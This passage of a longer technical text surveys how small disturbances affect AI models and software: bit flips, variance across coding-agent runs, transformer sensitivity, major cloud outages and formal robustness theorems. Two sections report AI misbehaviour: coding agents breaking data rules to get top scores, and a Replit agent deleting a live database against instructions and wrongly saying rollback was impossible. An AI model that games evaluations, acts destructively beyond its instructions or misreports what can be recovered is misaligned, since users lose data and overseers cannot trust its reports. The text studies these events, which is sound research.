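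A disturbance can also change the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. As with faults in ordinary programs, a random change usually does little, but the worst one does enormous damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random bit flips in the weights of a small model. Most trials left its predictions close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ruined them, and a single flipped bit was enough to reproduce some of these failures. In larger models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families, *SBFA* (2025) found that one altered bit among billions of weights could push accuracy below random guessing. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that the effect depends on which bit flips, and that one flip can make a model tend to write the same string whatever the input.

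### Repeated runs of one agent

An agent adds a second feedback loop. The network writes a command, a computer runs it, and the network reads the result before writing the next command.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems with automated tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. They ran each combination ten times per problem at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

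The share of problems an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten identical runs. Results on individual problems varied more. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on about 37% of the problems.

Two other studies show how totals can hide such changes. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 programming tasks switched between pass and fail when the researchers repeated one model's run at temperature zero, as did 12.7% of 820 tasks for a second model. *ReFold* (2026) reports a configuration that solved 37 of 50 tasks in one run and 39 in the next. Eight tasks changed, but the total rose by only two because five changed for the better and three for the worse.

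Bjarnason and colleagues trace two runs of a task that involved adding a method to a component of Django, a web framework. At temperature zero, both runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, after which one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

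The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to the early difference in phrasing. A single pair of runs is weak evidence for this, because the runs could have diverged again at any later token. Testing the claim would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured a wider range of outcomes on one task. Each agent received a working program that predicts which flights will leave late, and had to improve it. The researchers tested the resulting program on a million flights the agent had never seen. Its score was the probability that it ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148. They tested six pairings of agent and model, running each 52 times with the same instructions, data and computing budget.

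The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, so which run a user got mattered about as much as which agent. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002 in the cases checked. Almost all the variation therefore came from differences in the code the agents wrote.

In 302 of the 312 runs, the agent followed the rules on using data and improved the program, though sometimes by as little as 0.0007. In the other ten, it broke a rule, either by training on data reserved for evaluation or by using the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. One pairing broke the rules in five of its 52 runs. The seven highest scores all came from rule-breaking runs, so a user who kept the best-scoring program would have picked one of those. The researchers did not control conditions at the companies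 hosting the models, so the experiment shows how much a deployed system varies but does not isolate the effect of a particular disturbance.

### Different text and different consequences

Two runs can produce different text but have the same effect, as when two agents word their plans differently and then run the same command. Studies of rounding errors mostly measure changes in the text, but a safety case requires evidence about the consequences.

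| Study | What varied | Measure of text | Measure of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Batch size | 80 versions in 1,000 runs | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Hardware and batch size | Over 90% of answers diverged for one model | Accuracy on the same test had a standard deviation of 1 point |
| Jaca and colleagues | Noise in the prompt's representation | Jumps once a token differed | None |
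| *When Stability Fails* | Wording | None | Overlap between lists of chosen genes |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Repetition | First difference within 1% of the run | Solved or not |
| *WatchPoint* | Repetition | None | About 12% of tasks switched |
| *ReFold* | Repetition | None | 5 to 18 of 50 tasks switched |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Repetition | None | Program quality and rule-breaking |

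In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the texts diverged, but the model's accuracy on the 500 problems hardly changed. Individual answers may still have changed, since new correct answers can offset new errors. On a harder test of only 30 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was 9 points, or nearly three problems.

Even coding benchmarks measure consequences narrowly, because they rely on tests, which rarely check for forbidden actions. Of these studies, only Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's checked every finished program for a forbidden action.

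### Why one symbol often matters little

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some stability in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that changing any symbol except the last in an input of n symbols moves the final internal state by at most a constant divided by n, so the effect shrinks as the input gets longer. The theorem covers soft attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from all positions.

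The proof first limits the weight that one position can receive. Attention scores lie between −A and A, where A is fixed by the network, so no weight exceeds e²ᴬ/(n − 1). In the first layer, the changed symbol therefore moves the average at any other position by an amount proportional to 1/n. In the next layer, each of these positions receives a small weight times the large change at the altered position, plus an average of the small changes elsewhere. Both parts are again proportional to 1/n. The constant grows with each layer, but the number of layers is fixed. Because the output function is Lipschitz, nearly equal internal states produce nearly equal probabilities.

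Transformers struggle to determine parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. This is because flipping any bit changes the answer but, in a long string, hardly changes the network's internal state. Hahn proved that predictions that depend on parity become no better than chance as the strings grow.

The size of the constant A determines whether the bound is useful. If A is 1, each symbol in an input of 1,001 symbols has at most 0.74% of the weight. If A is 5, the bound is above 100% until the input exceeds 22,000 symbols, and it reaches 1% only at about 2.2 million. Hahn acknowledges that the result holds only in the limit of long inputs, and that attention in trained networks often concentrates on a few positions.

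For an agent, the exception for the last symbol matters more. When a rounding error changes a token, that token is the last symbol the network reads at the next step, so the theorem does not limit its effect on that step. After hundreds more tokens, many of those may differ too. If half the text differs, the separate bounds for each symbol add up to a constant that does not shrink with n.

Later papers study which functions transformers tend to learn. A function has low sensitivity if few single-symbol changes alter its output. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when a transformer fits a highly sensitive function, small changes to its weights spoil the fit. In its experiments, this fragility grew with input length for parity but not for majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s). *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding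 Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights has some input strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. It also reports that the preference for low sensitivity persists after training. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), other researchers found that lower sensitivity tends to accompany better robustness.

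These results help explain why models tolerate most typing errors, but low sensitivity does not rule out thresholds. Transformers learn the majority function well, for example. Among random strings of 101 bits, about 84% keep the same majority no matter which bit flips. The other 16% have 50 or 51 ones, so a single flip can reverse the majority.

### A smooth policy in an abrupt environment

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has read. At temperatures above zero, the policy can be smooth even if the environment is not. Suppose that rewording a prompt raises the probability that an agent deletes a £1 million database from 0.10% to 0.11%. The expected loss rises by only £100, but in any single run the loss is either nothing or £1 million.

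A smooth policy gives a limited guarantee. Suppose we run an agent with two slightly different prompts and use the same random numbers to pick actions in both runs. Suppose also that as long as the runs have matched, their next actions differ with probability at most δ. If the environment responds identically to identical actions, the runs match for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. This bound has the same form as Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for an imperfect world model, so it also weakens with time. It limits the chance of a first difference but not what happens afterwards.

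The effect of a change in the model's output depends on the environment. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers to the question of where Feynman was born, so it doesn't matter to a reader which one the model writes. But in a command to delete files, one extra space can empty a folder, however smooth the policy that produced the command.

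## Outages that began with a small change

An extra space in a delete command harms one computer. Large companies run the same software on thousands or millions of machines, so a mistake of similar size can stop an entire service. After the worst of these failures, operators often publish a report that traces the damage to its first cause.

### CrowdStrike: one condition too many

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new detection rules to the Windows computers that ran its software. Computers crashed around the world, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected.

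CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this happened. Each rule of a certain type could set conditions on 21 inputs, but the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. For months this made no difference, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing input. One of the two rules added that day had a specific condition there, so the program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and caused a memory fault. The program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such a fault crashes the whole computer.

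CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but all 12 of its automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place. A separate program checked each new rule before release, but it was built on the false assumption that customers' computers would supply 21 inputs. Checking the length of the list would have prevented the crashes, as would a single test with a specific condition in the 21st place. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a few customers first, most of the others would have avoided the crashes. It has since adopted all three measures. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

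### Cloudflare: a file with too many rows

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out bots and attacks. On 18 November 2025, many of its customers' sites showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) called this its worst outage since 2019.

The first cause was a change to the permissions in a database. Every five minutes, an automatic query on this database produced a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, so under the new permissions it also read a second set of the same tables and listed features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that routes traffic had room for 200. The new file exceeded this limit, and the latest version of the software stopped with an error.

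Cloudflare copied each new file to every machine in its network, so the fault soon spread to all of them. At first the network kept recovering, because engineers were introducing the new permissions to the database in stages, and a file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query. A good file completely replaced a bad one, much as a "set" or "reset" erases a latch's previous state. The repeated recoveries misled the engineers into suspecting an attack.

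An older version of the routing software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore blocked many people as well. Cloudflare ended the outage by manually restoring an earlier file. A month later, Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that the software should have fallen back on safe default values. Visitors would then have reached the sites, and at worst the bot detection would have been less accurate.

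### Amazon: a late write

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with a delay. Computers find an online service by looking up its name in a directory, which returns numerical addresses. Three copies of one program updated the directory entries for DynamoDB, a widely used Amazon database, by applying a series of plans.

On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). At the start, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it wrote to the main entry, another copy had applied a much newer plan, and the late write replaced that plan with the old one. The other copy then deleted the plan now in use during its routine clean-up of old plans. This removed every address from the entry, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB in that region. It also left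 the system unable to apply any later plan, so engineers had to intervene. Checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing would have prevented the overwrite.

Engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure. In a contracting system, the effects would have faded from then on, but the disruption went on for almost 12 more hours. A system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a lease with each of them, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases had run out during the night. When the system tried to renew them, there were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting its machines.

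This left a backlog of network settings for newly started servers. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before their settings arrived. The tests failed, so the checks took working equipment out of service.

### Microsoft: a fix from July

On 12 November 2026, most affected users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) cites reports from 74 countries and territories of trouble with Microsoft products.

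The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July on its gateway servers, which pass users' connections to services such as Exchange. Under certain workloads, processes on a server blocked one another until the machine stopped responding. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, the fix reached systems worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without visible effect. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful hardware, and newer machines with more processor cores were more vulnerable.

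According to Microsoft (2026), three conditions together triggered the defect: some servers were out of use, traffic from its meetings service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says that without the defect, even this combination would have been within the normal range.

When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the others, which became overloaded and began to fail too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. A barrier meant to contain failures within one part of the network was also faulty. When engineers brought servers back, the backlog of requests overloaded them and they failed again. The normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers wrote a new update. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage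 happened* (2026) describes five steps for each server, including two restarts. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

### When one command is enough

Three months after its November outage, Cloudflare had another, caused by two missing characters. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, to Cloudflare and sometimes ask it to remove one. Staff did this by hand until engineers wrote a task that requested the list of prefixes awaiting deletion and deleted everything on it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, reproduce the request, which ended in `?pending_delete` with no value. The server ignored the empty flag and returned every prefix. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, reads the code as expecting `?pending_delete=true`, but any value would have worked, so adding the two characters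 `=1` would have been enough.

The task deleted prefixes for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. By then it had deleted about 1,100, a quarter of the total, and full recovery came six hours after the start. The other customers were unaffected because the task worked through the list gradually. The task was part of Cloudflare's programme to make such changes safer. The company had tested the removal process as a customer would use it, but not with a program acting by itself.

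In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He reported on X that the agent had wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, after he told it to make no more changes. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

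Lemkin's posts are good evidence of what happened to his data but weaker evidence of why, because they rely partly on the agent's own explanations. The application had one live database and the agent had permission to change it, so the damage did not depend on copying between machines.

### Copying and overload

In both the CrowdStrike outage and Cloudflare's November outage, a small difference in a file crossed a threshold and caused a crash, and automatic copying spread the file to every machine. The file crashed each machine directly. One crash did not cause the next, so there was no feedback loop, and the number of crashes depended on how many machines received the file.

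At Microsoft, each failure made further failures more likely, as in a feedback loop with a gain above 1. Suppose ten servers share traffic equally, and each fails above 100 requests per second. At 880 requests per second, each server handles 88. If one fails, the other nine handle about 98 each and keep working. At 920 requests per second, each handles 92, and if one fails, the others get about 102 each and all fail. Amazon's lease system had a similar loop, in which attempts that timed out created more work.

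Unlike the ten servers, the water tank had the same loop gain however small the disturbance, so an engineer could have measured it safely by changing the heating slightly. When one server fails at 880 requests, no others follow. At 920 requests, an increase of less than 5%, the other nine fail too. A test at 880 would not reveal this. For the same reason, Microsoft could learn little from three months of trouble-free running.

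### Limiting the spread

Operators can't stop making small changes. During one week in April 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of a single system. Most remedies therefore try to limit how far a bad change can spread.

In a staged release, a change first reaches a small group of machines, then larger groups if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare already released new software this way, starting with its own employees and then its free customers, and could automatically restore the previous version if a problem appeared at any stage. But settings and data files skipped these stages and reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that these files now go through staged release in most cases.

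Cells are separate copies of a service, each for a different group of customers, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. Cloudflare has divided one of its systems into cells and updates the cell for free customers first. Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and separate pools of gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

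Operators are also limiting how fast automatic systems can act. Load balancers share traffic among servers, and AWS is adding a cap on how much capacity one can remove after failed health checks. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that would stop a program from withdrawing prefixes too fast or too broadly.

None of these measures makes the change itself less harmful. A staged release would send a rule that tests a missing input to fewer vulnerable computers, but the rule would still crash each one it reached.

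Staged release also works only if the fault appears at an early stage. Google's outage of 12 June 2025 came from faulty code that had been released region by region in Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud comply with customers' policies and quotas. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the faulty code never ran during this release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.

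An outage of Google's cloud began when someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, according to a copy of the incident report posted by Ventrata (2025), a Google customer. The code had no instructions for a blank field, so it crashed in every region. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the fault. GitLab, which hosts software projects on Google's cloud, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

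Microsoft's defect also went undetected during a staged release that lasted several weeks. Both defects resemble the finite-state machine described earlier, which holds a hidden bit for any length of time and acts on it once, when the right input arrives. Waiting longer at each stage does not help if that input doesn't arrive during the wait, and an attacker who knows how long the stages last can send it afterwards.

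### What incident reports leave out

These reports show that a very small change can have a very large effect, but not how often this happens, because harmless changes produce no report. AWS publishes its summaries only for events with "broad and significant customer impact". Cloudflare's query produced a file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and only the bad ones of November 2025 led to a public report. The experiments that made random changes to programs included the harmless cases, which were common.

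One counterexample is enough to refute a contraction argument, even if we don't know how often small changes cause outages. An operator deciding how often to update its software does need to know that frequency. Some software teams track their change failure rate, the share of releases they have to repair or withdraw. But this rate includes misplaced buttons as well as global outages, so an operator could learn little about the risk of the worst outcome even from an accurate figure.

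Whether the first cause was small also depends on which event is counted as first. For CrowdStrike, it could be the rule released in July or the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs, which dated from February. For Microsoft, it could be the July fix, the servers out of use or the extra traffic from Teams. Many large outages have no small trigger. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists hardware limits and cooling problems among the year's main causes, along with software bugs.

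The operators write these reports themselves, and the details do not always agree. Cloudflare first reported that the main disruption on 18 November lasted from 11:20 to 14:30, over three hours, but in its plan the following month it gave the length as about two hours and ten minutes. In the first report, Cloudflare also wrote that the faulty file doubled in size, although 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed the limit of 200. Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the basic explanation, but an outsider can't reconstruct the failure exactly from what Cloudflare has published.

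## Recovery and proportional response in discrete machines

During Cloudflare's November outage, the network recovered completely each time a good file replaced a bad one, even though a network that stores its customers' settings cannot contract. A contraction argument would show that two runs eventually match in every respect, but a safety case only needs the harm to stay in proportion to the disturbance and then die away. Several theorems give guarantees of this kind for discrete machines.

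### Costs instead of distances

Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a property called input-output dynamical stability. The designer chooses two cost functions. The input cost I says how serious the disturbance is at each step, and is 0 if there is none. The output cost O says how far the system's behaviour is from what the designer wants, and is 0 if the behaviour is right. The system is stable if every run satisfies, at every time t,

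O(t) ≤ the largest value of μ(γ(I(s)), t − s) over all times s from 0 to t.

Here γ converts the cost of a disturbance into the highest output cost it may cause, with γ(0) = 0. The function μ(c, n) gives what is left of a cost c after n steps. It starts at c and falls towards 0 as n grows.

Suppose γ multiplies a cost by 4 and μ halves it at every step. A single disturbance of cost 2 then allows an output cost of at most 8 at first, followed by 4, 2, 1 and ½. If output costs are whole numbers, the behaviour must be entirely correct from the fourth step after the disturbance. If disturbances of cost 2 keep coming, the output cost still never exceeds 8, because the formula takes the largest term, not the sum. Our water tank also satisfies the inequality if it starts at the right temperature, with γ(e) = 4e and a μ that removes a quarter of the cost every hour.

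A bound on the effects of disturbances is worth little by itself for a finite machine, since having finitely many states and inputs already limits how large those effects can be. The inequality also requires the machine to behave correctly without disturbances and to return to correct behaviour after one. Rungger and Tabuada also give a weaker version, with a constant added to the right-hand side, for systems that never quite return to normal.

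The inequality compares each run with the desired behaviour, so two runs need not converge and the states need no metric. A machine with memory can therefore satisfy it. Suppose a latch stores which of two equally good printers an office uses. A stray "set" may change the bit permanently, but the output cost is 0 either way. If the latch instead controls whether a fire alarm is on, a stray "reset" turns the alarm off, and the output cost is 1 at every step until someone turns it back on. No μ that falls to 0 can then satisfy the inequality.

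The two latches work identically and differ only in their costs. In the tank, physics linked distance to harm because higher temperatures were more dangerous, but here the designer has to supply that link by writing the cost function. If the designer forgets to assign a cost to deleted backups, a system that deletes them can pass the test.

Rungger and Tabuada report that algorithms can check whether a discrete system satisfies the inequality, and construct a controller that enforces it, in polynomial time. Many questions about programs are much harder to answer, but the number of states still doubles with every bit of memory. Rungger and Tabuada also show how to split the design of a system with physical and digital parts. A continuous design handles sensor noise, a discrete design handles faults such as lost messages, and the combined system satisfies the inequality for both.

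Controllers that do the same job in normal conditions can differ in how well they handle disturbances. Suppose a counter between 0 and 100 should return to 0, and a disturbance can raise it by up to 2 at every step. A controller that subtracts 1 per step brings the counter to 0 when there is no disturbance, but the disturbance can drive the counter to 100. A controller that subtracts 3 per step, stopping at 0, brings the counter to within 2 of 0 and keeps it there despite the disturbance.

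In *A Theory of Robust Software Synthesis*, Majumdar, Render and Tabuada (2011) give polynomial-time algorithms for finding the better kind of controller. They put a metric on the states and assume only that each disturbance moves the system at most a distance g from where it would otherwise have gone. Their controller brings the system within σg of its target, with σ as small as possible. They also show that standard methods, which ignore disturbances, can produce controllers as fragile as the first one above.

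In one example, the states are strings of bits, a disturbance flips one bit, and the metric is Hamming distance. The algorithm guarantees that the system will end within a certain number of bits of its target. This guarantee is useless, even when it holds, if one of the bits that still differ gives a stranger access to the system.

### A ring that recovers from any state

Dijkstra (1974) showed how discrete machines can recover without a metric, fourteen years before he argued that computing has no useful one. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, he considered machines that must take turns although each can see only its neighbours. He called such a system self-stabilizing if it always reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever permitted moves it makes. In a legitimate state, the system is working correctly and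 every permitted move leads to another legitimate state.

Take four machines in a ring, A, B, C and D, each holding a number from 0 to 3. A machine may move only when it has a "privilege", which depends on its own number and its predecessor's:

- B, C and D each have a privilege when their number differs from their predecessor's. To move, they copy the predecessor's number.
- A's predecessor is D. A has a privilege when the two numbers are equal. To move, it adds 1 to its own number, going from 3 back to 0.

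When the ring is working correctly, exactly one machine has a privilege, which could stand for the right to write to a shared file. A fault could leave the numbers at 1, 0, 2, 1, giving all four machines a privilege at once. An opponent chooses which machine moves next.

| Move | A | B | C | D | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C, D |
| A adds 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, D |
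| D copies C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | A, B, C |
| A adds 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | B, C |
| C copies B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | B, D |
| B copies A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | C, D |
| C copies B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | D |

After six moves only D has a privilege. D then copies the 3, which gives A the only privilege, and from then on the privilege travels round the ring.

The ring recovers from every other state too. Some machine can always move, because if B, C and D all match their predecessors, all four machines hold the same number and A has a privilege. Between moves by A, B can move at most once, C at most twice and D at most three times, so A moves after at most six moves by the others. B, C and D hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers is missing from all of them. A reaches a missing number in at most three moves, and the others cannot acquire it first because new numbers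 enter the ring only through A. A then cannot move again until D holds the same number, which can reach D only through B and C. At that point all four machines hold the same number and only A has a privilege. By this count, recovery takes at most 27 moves.

The tank's guarantee depended on measuring the unmodelled effects at no more than 0.4 degrees an hour, but the ring needs no such limit. *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* (2015) explains that the designer of a self-stabilizing system assumes faults may have corrupted the state in any way, rather than working out how much damage they can do. This helps greatly when the model leaves out the processor, the memory chips and the compiler, provided that faults stop for long enough and leave the rules intact.

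Two runs can both recover and still disagree. In normal operation the ring goes round a cycle of 16 states. If one ring holds 3, 3, 3, 2 and another holds 3, 3, 3, 3, both are working correctly, but if they move at the same pace, the first will always be one move behind. The ring therefore does not contract in any metric. It converges to a set of correct behaviours, and its history determines where in that set it ends up. Rungger and Tabuada count self-stabilizing systems as a special case of their definition. For the ring, the output cost could be the number of surplus privileges.

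The guarantee also does not cover what happens before the ring has recovered. While several machines have a privilege, they can all write to the shared file at once, and the ring will not repair the file afterwards.

A system cannot recover lost user data unless it has redundant copies. A self-stabilizing program can restore a number that its rules determine, but those rules do not determine what a user wrote in a letter. With three copies, a majority vote can restore the letter after a fault in one of them. But if a fault changes all three copies in the same way, the memory is exactly as it would be if the user had saved the altered text. No program that works from this memory can distinguish the two cases, so none can recover the letter from every corrupted state and still let the user edit it.

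### Small-gain theorems without continuity

Two theorems show that discontinuity alone does not rule out small-gain reasoning in software, even though the thermostat seemed to fall outside the small-gain condition because its response has no finite Lipschitz constant.

In a 2006 paper, Tarraf and colleagues proved the first for systems whose inputs and outputs come from finite sets of symbols. Each symbol gets a numerical weight. A system is gain stable if the total weight of its outputs never exceeds the total weight of its inputs by more than some fixed amount, however long it runs.

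Consider two such systems in a loop. The first, S, receives an external input u and a signal w from the second, and produces an output y and a signal z. The second, Δ, turns z back into w. The two conditions are that these running totals never fall below some fixed level:

- for S, the sum of ρ₁(u, w) − μ₁(y, z)
- for Δ, the sum of ρ₂(z) − μ₂(w)

The theorem says that the loop as a whole then satisfies a condition of the same form, in which the sum of ρ(u) − μ(y) never falls below a fixed level. The new weights are

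- ρ(u) = the largest value of ρ₁(u, w) − μ₂(w) over all w
- μ(y) = the smallest value of μ₁(y, z) − ρ₂(z) over all z

The proof simply adds the two totals. To be useful, the new weights should be 0 for harmless symbols and positive for the others.

The same reasoning applies to error messages. Suppose program A sends program B one report for every two error messages it receives, plus at most three extra reports in all. B sends back at most one error message per report. If A receives 100 error messages from outside and B receives Z reports, then Z is at most ½(100 + Z) + 3, so it cannot exceed 106. This calculation does not require continuity. If A sent a report for every message it received, the loop gain would be 1 and a single error could circulate forever.

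Tarraf and colleagues apply their theorem to a queue. Packets arrive at a buffer, and a server removes up to r of them per step. At most αn + β packets arrive in any n steps, so α limits the long-run arrival rate and β limits the size of a burst. They show that the queue stays bounded if r is at least α. The ratio α/r serves as the loop gain.

Suppose at most αn + β packets arrive in any n steps, and the server removes r packets per step while the queue is not empty. Over the n steps since the queue was last empty, or since the start if it has never been empty, the server has removed rn packets. If r is at least α, the queue therefore never exceeds its initial length by more than β. With α = 8, β = 20 and r = 10, an initially empty queue never holds more than 20 packets. If the server slows to 7 packets per step, the queue can grow by one packet per step without limit.

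The second theorem is an incremental version, which applies to the differences between two runs. The proofs about finite machines showed that incremental stability requires a machine to forget its starting state. The second theorem therefore covers fewer systems than the first, which also applies to machines that remember their starting state.

The incremental property has a practical use in error-correcting codes. An encoder turns a stream of data into a longer stream that a receiver can decode despite noise. Tarraf and colleagues mention that some encoders are "catastrophic", meaning that finitely many differences between two encoded streams can correspond to infinitely many differences in the data. For example, suppose an encoder sends two bits for every data bit. The first is 1 if the data bit differs from the previous one, and the second is 1 if it differs from the one before that. If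 the data count as 0 before the start, a stream of all 0s is encoded as all 0s, and a stream of all 1s is encoded as 11, then 01, then all 0s. Three transmission errors can therefore make the receiver decode every later bit wrongly. Incremental stability of the decoding map rules this out.

The second theorem needs no finite set of symbols and no continuity. Grüne and Sigurani, in *A Lyapunov based nonlinear small-gain theorem for discontinuous discrete-time large-scale systems*, consider networks of parts whose states are real numbers and may jump from step to step. For each part, a Lyapunov function measures how far the part is from rest. The theorem requires two bounds on this measure:

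- If the part is far from rest compared with the signals reaching it, the measure must fall.
- If it is not, the measure after the next step must be at most some gain times those signals, or times the outside disturbance if that gives more.

The second bound accounts for jumps, which can carry a part far from rest in one step. Grüne and Sigurani found, somewhat to their surprise, that only the gains in this bound have to satisfy the small-gain condition. For two parts, the condition means that any signal must shrink each time it goes round the loop. If this condition holds, the theorem guarantees that the whole network's distance from rest stays below the largest of three quantities: a term that depends on the starting distance and decays over time, a bound that depends on the largest disturbance, and a constant δ.

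A simple loop with a jump satisfies the condition. At each step, the next x is 0.9y if y is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and the next y is 0.9x. Changing y from 0.999 to 1 changes the next x from 0 to 0.9, yet from any positive starting values, the larger of x and y shrinks by at least 10% per step.

The constant δ makes room for systems that never settle, such as one with a thermostat. Suppose that a thermostat adds 5 degrees in the next hour if the water tank is less than 8 degrees above its surroundings, and nothing otherwise. The model is

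x(t+1) = ½x(t) + 5 if x(t) is below 8, and ½x(t) if it is not.

A tank that starts below 9 degrees never reaches 9. If its temperature is below 8, the next temperature is below 4 + 5 = 9, and if it is between 8 and 9, the next is below 4.5. If sunlight and draughts change the temperature by up to 0.4 degrees an hour, the same calculation gives a limit of 9.4, which is still below the dangerous temperature of 10.

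Two tanks that start at 7.99 and 8 degrees will be at 8.995 and 4 degrees an hour later, so their temperatures do not stay close. The model's temperature bound still holds for the real tank once a small margin is added, and a safety case about overheating needs only that bound.

Small-gain reasoning fails in software when the smallest possible disturbance already has an unacceptable effect. In Cloudflare's February outage, the gain was about 1,100 deleted address blocks per missing value, which is finite but still unacceptable. Small-gain reasoning also fails when the effect is permanent, because the harm continues long after the disturbance ends.

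### Programs whose output changes in proportion

Some programs with branches still respond smoothly to their inputs. Rungger and Tabuada describe a method from *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010), in which Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman treat a program as a function from input data to output data and define it as robust if that function is continuous. The program must stop on every input, so the method does not cover software that runs indefinitely, such as a server.

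A program that calculates income tax at 20% on the first £50,000 and 40% on the rest has a branch at £50,000, but both sides of the branch give a tax of £10,000 there. An extra pound of income never adds more than 40 pence of tax, so the program is Lipschitz with a constant of 0.4.

A careless programmer might instead charge 40% on the whole income once it exceeds £50,000. Someone who earns £50,000 then pays £10,000, and someone who earns a penny more pays just over £20,000. The function jumps, so it is not Lipschitz on real numbers. To prove a program continuous, we have to check that the two sides of every branch agree wherever the program switches between them.

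Real computers can represent only finitely many numbers, and Majumdar and colleagues point out that every function from a finite set to the real numbers is Lipschitz. Since a Lipschitz constant always exists in this setting, what matters is its size. If incomes are whole pounds up to some maximum, the careless program has a constant of about 10,000.

Constants also multiply when one program passes its output to another. If each of 30 steps can double a difference, the whole chain can multiply it by about a billion.

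*Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (Henzinger, Otop and Samanta, 2014) applies the idea of proportional response to machines that read one string and write another. It calls a machine K-robust if the distance between two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. Two of its examples use Hamming distance. In the first, the machine repeats the first letter of its input for as long as the input lasts, so one wrong letter at the start makes every output letter wrong, and the machine is not K-robust for any K. In the second, the same mistake changes only the first output letter, and the machine is 1-robust.

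For many machines, an algorithm can check this property by running two copies of the machine side by side on two inputs and keeping a score. It adds K each time the input letters differ and subtracts 1 each time the output letters differ. The machine is K-robust exactly if no pair of inputs can bring the score below 0. For the machine that repeats its first letter, two inputs that differ only in that letter bring the score to −1 after K + 1 letters.

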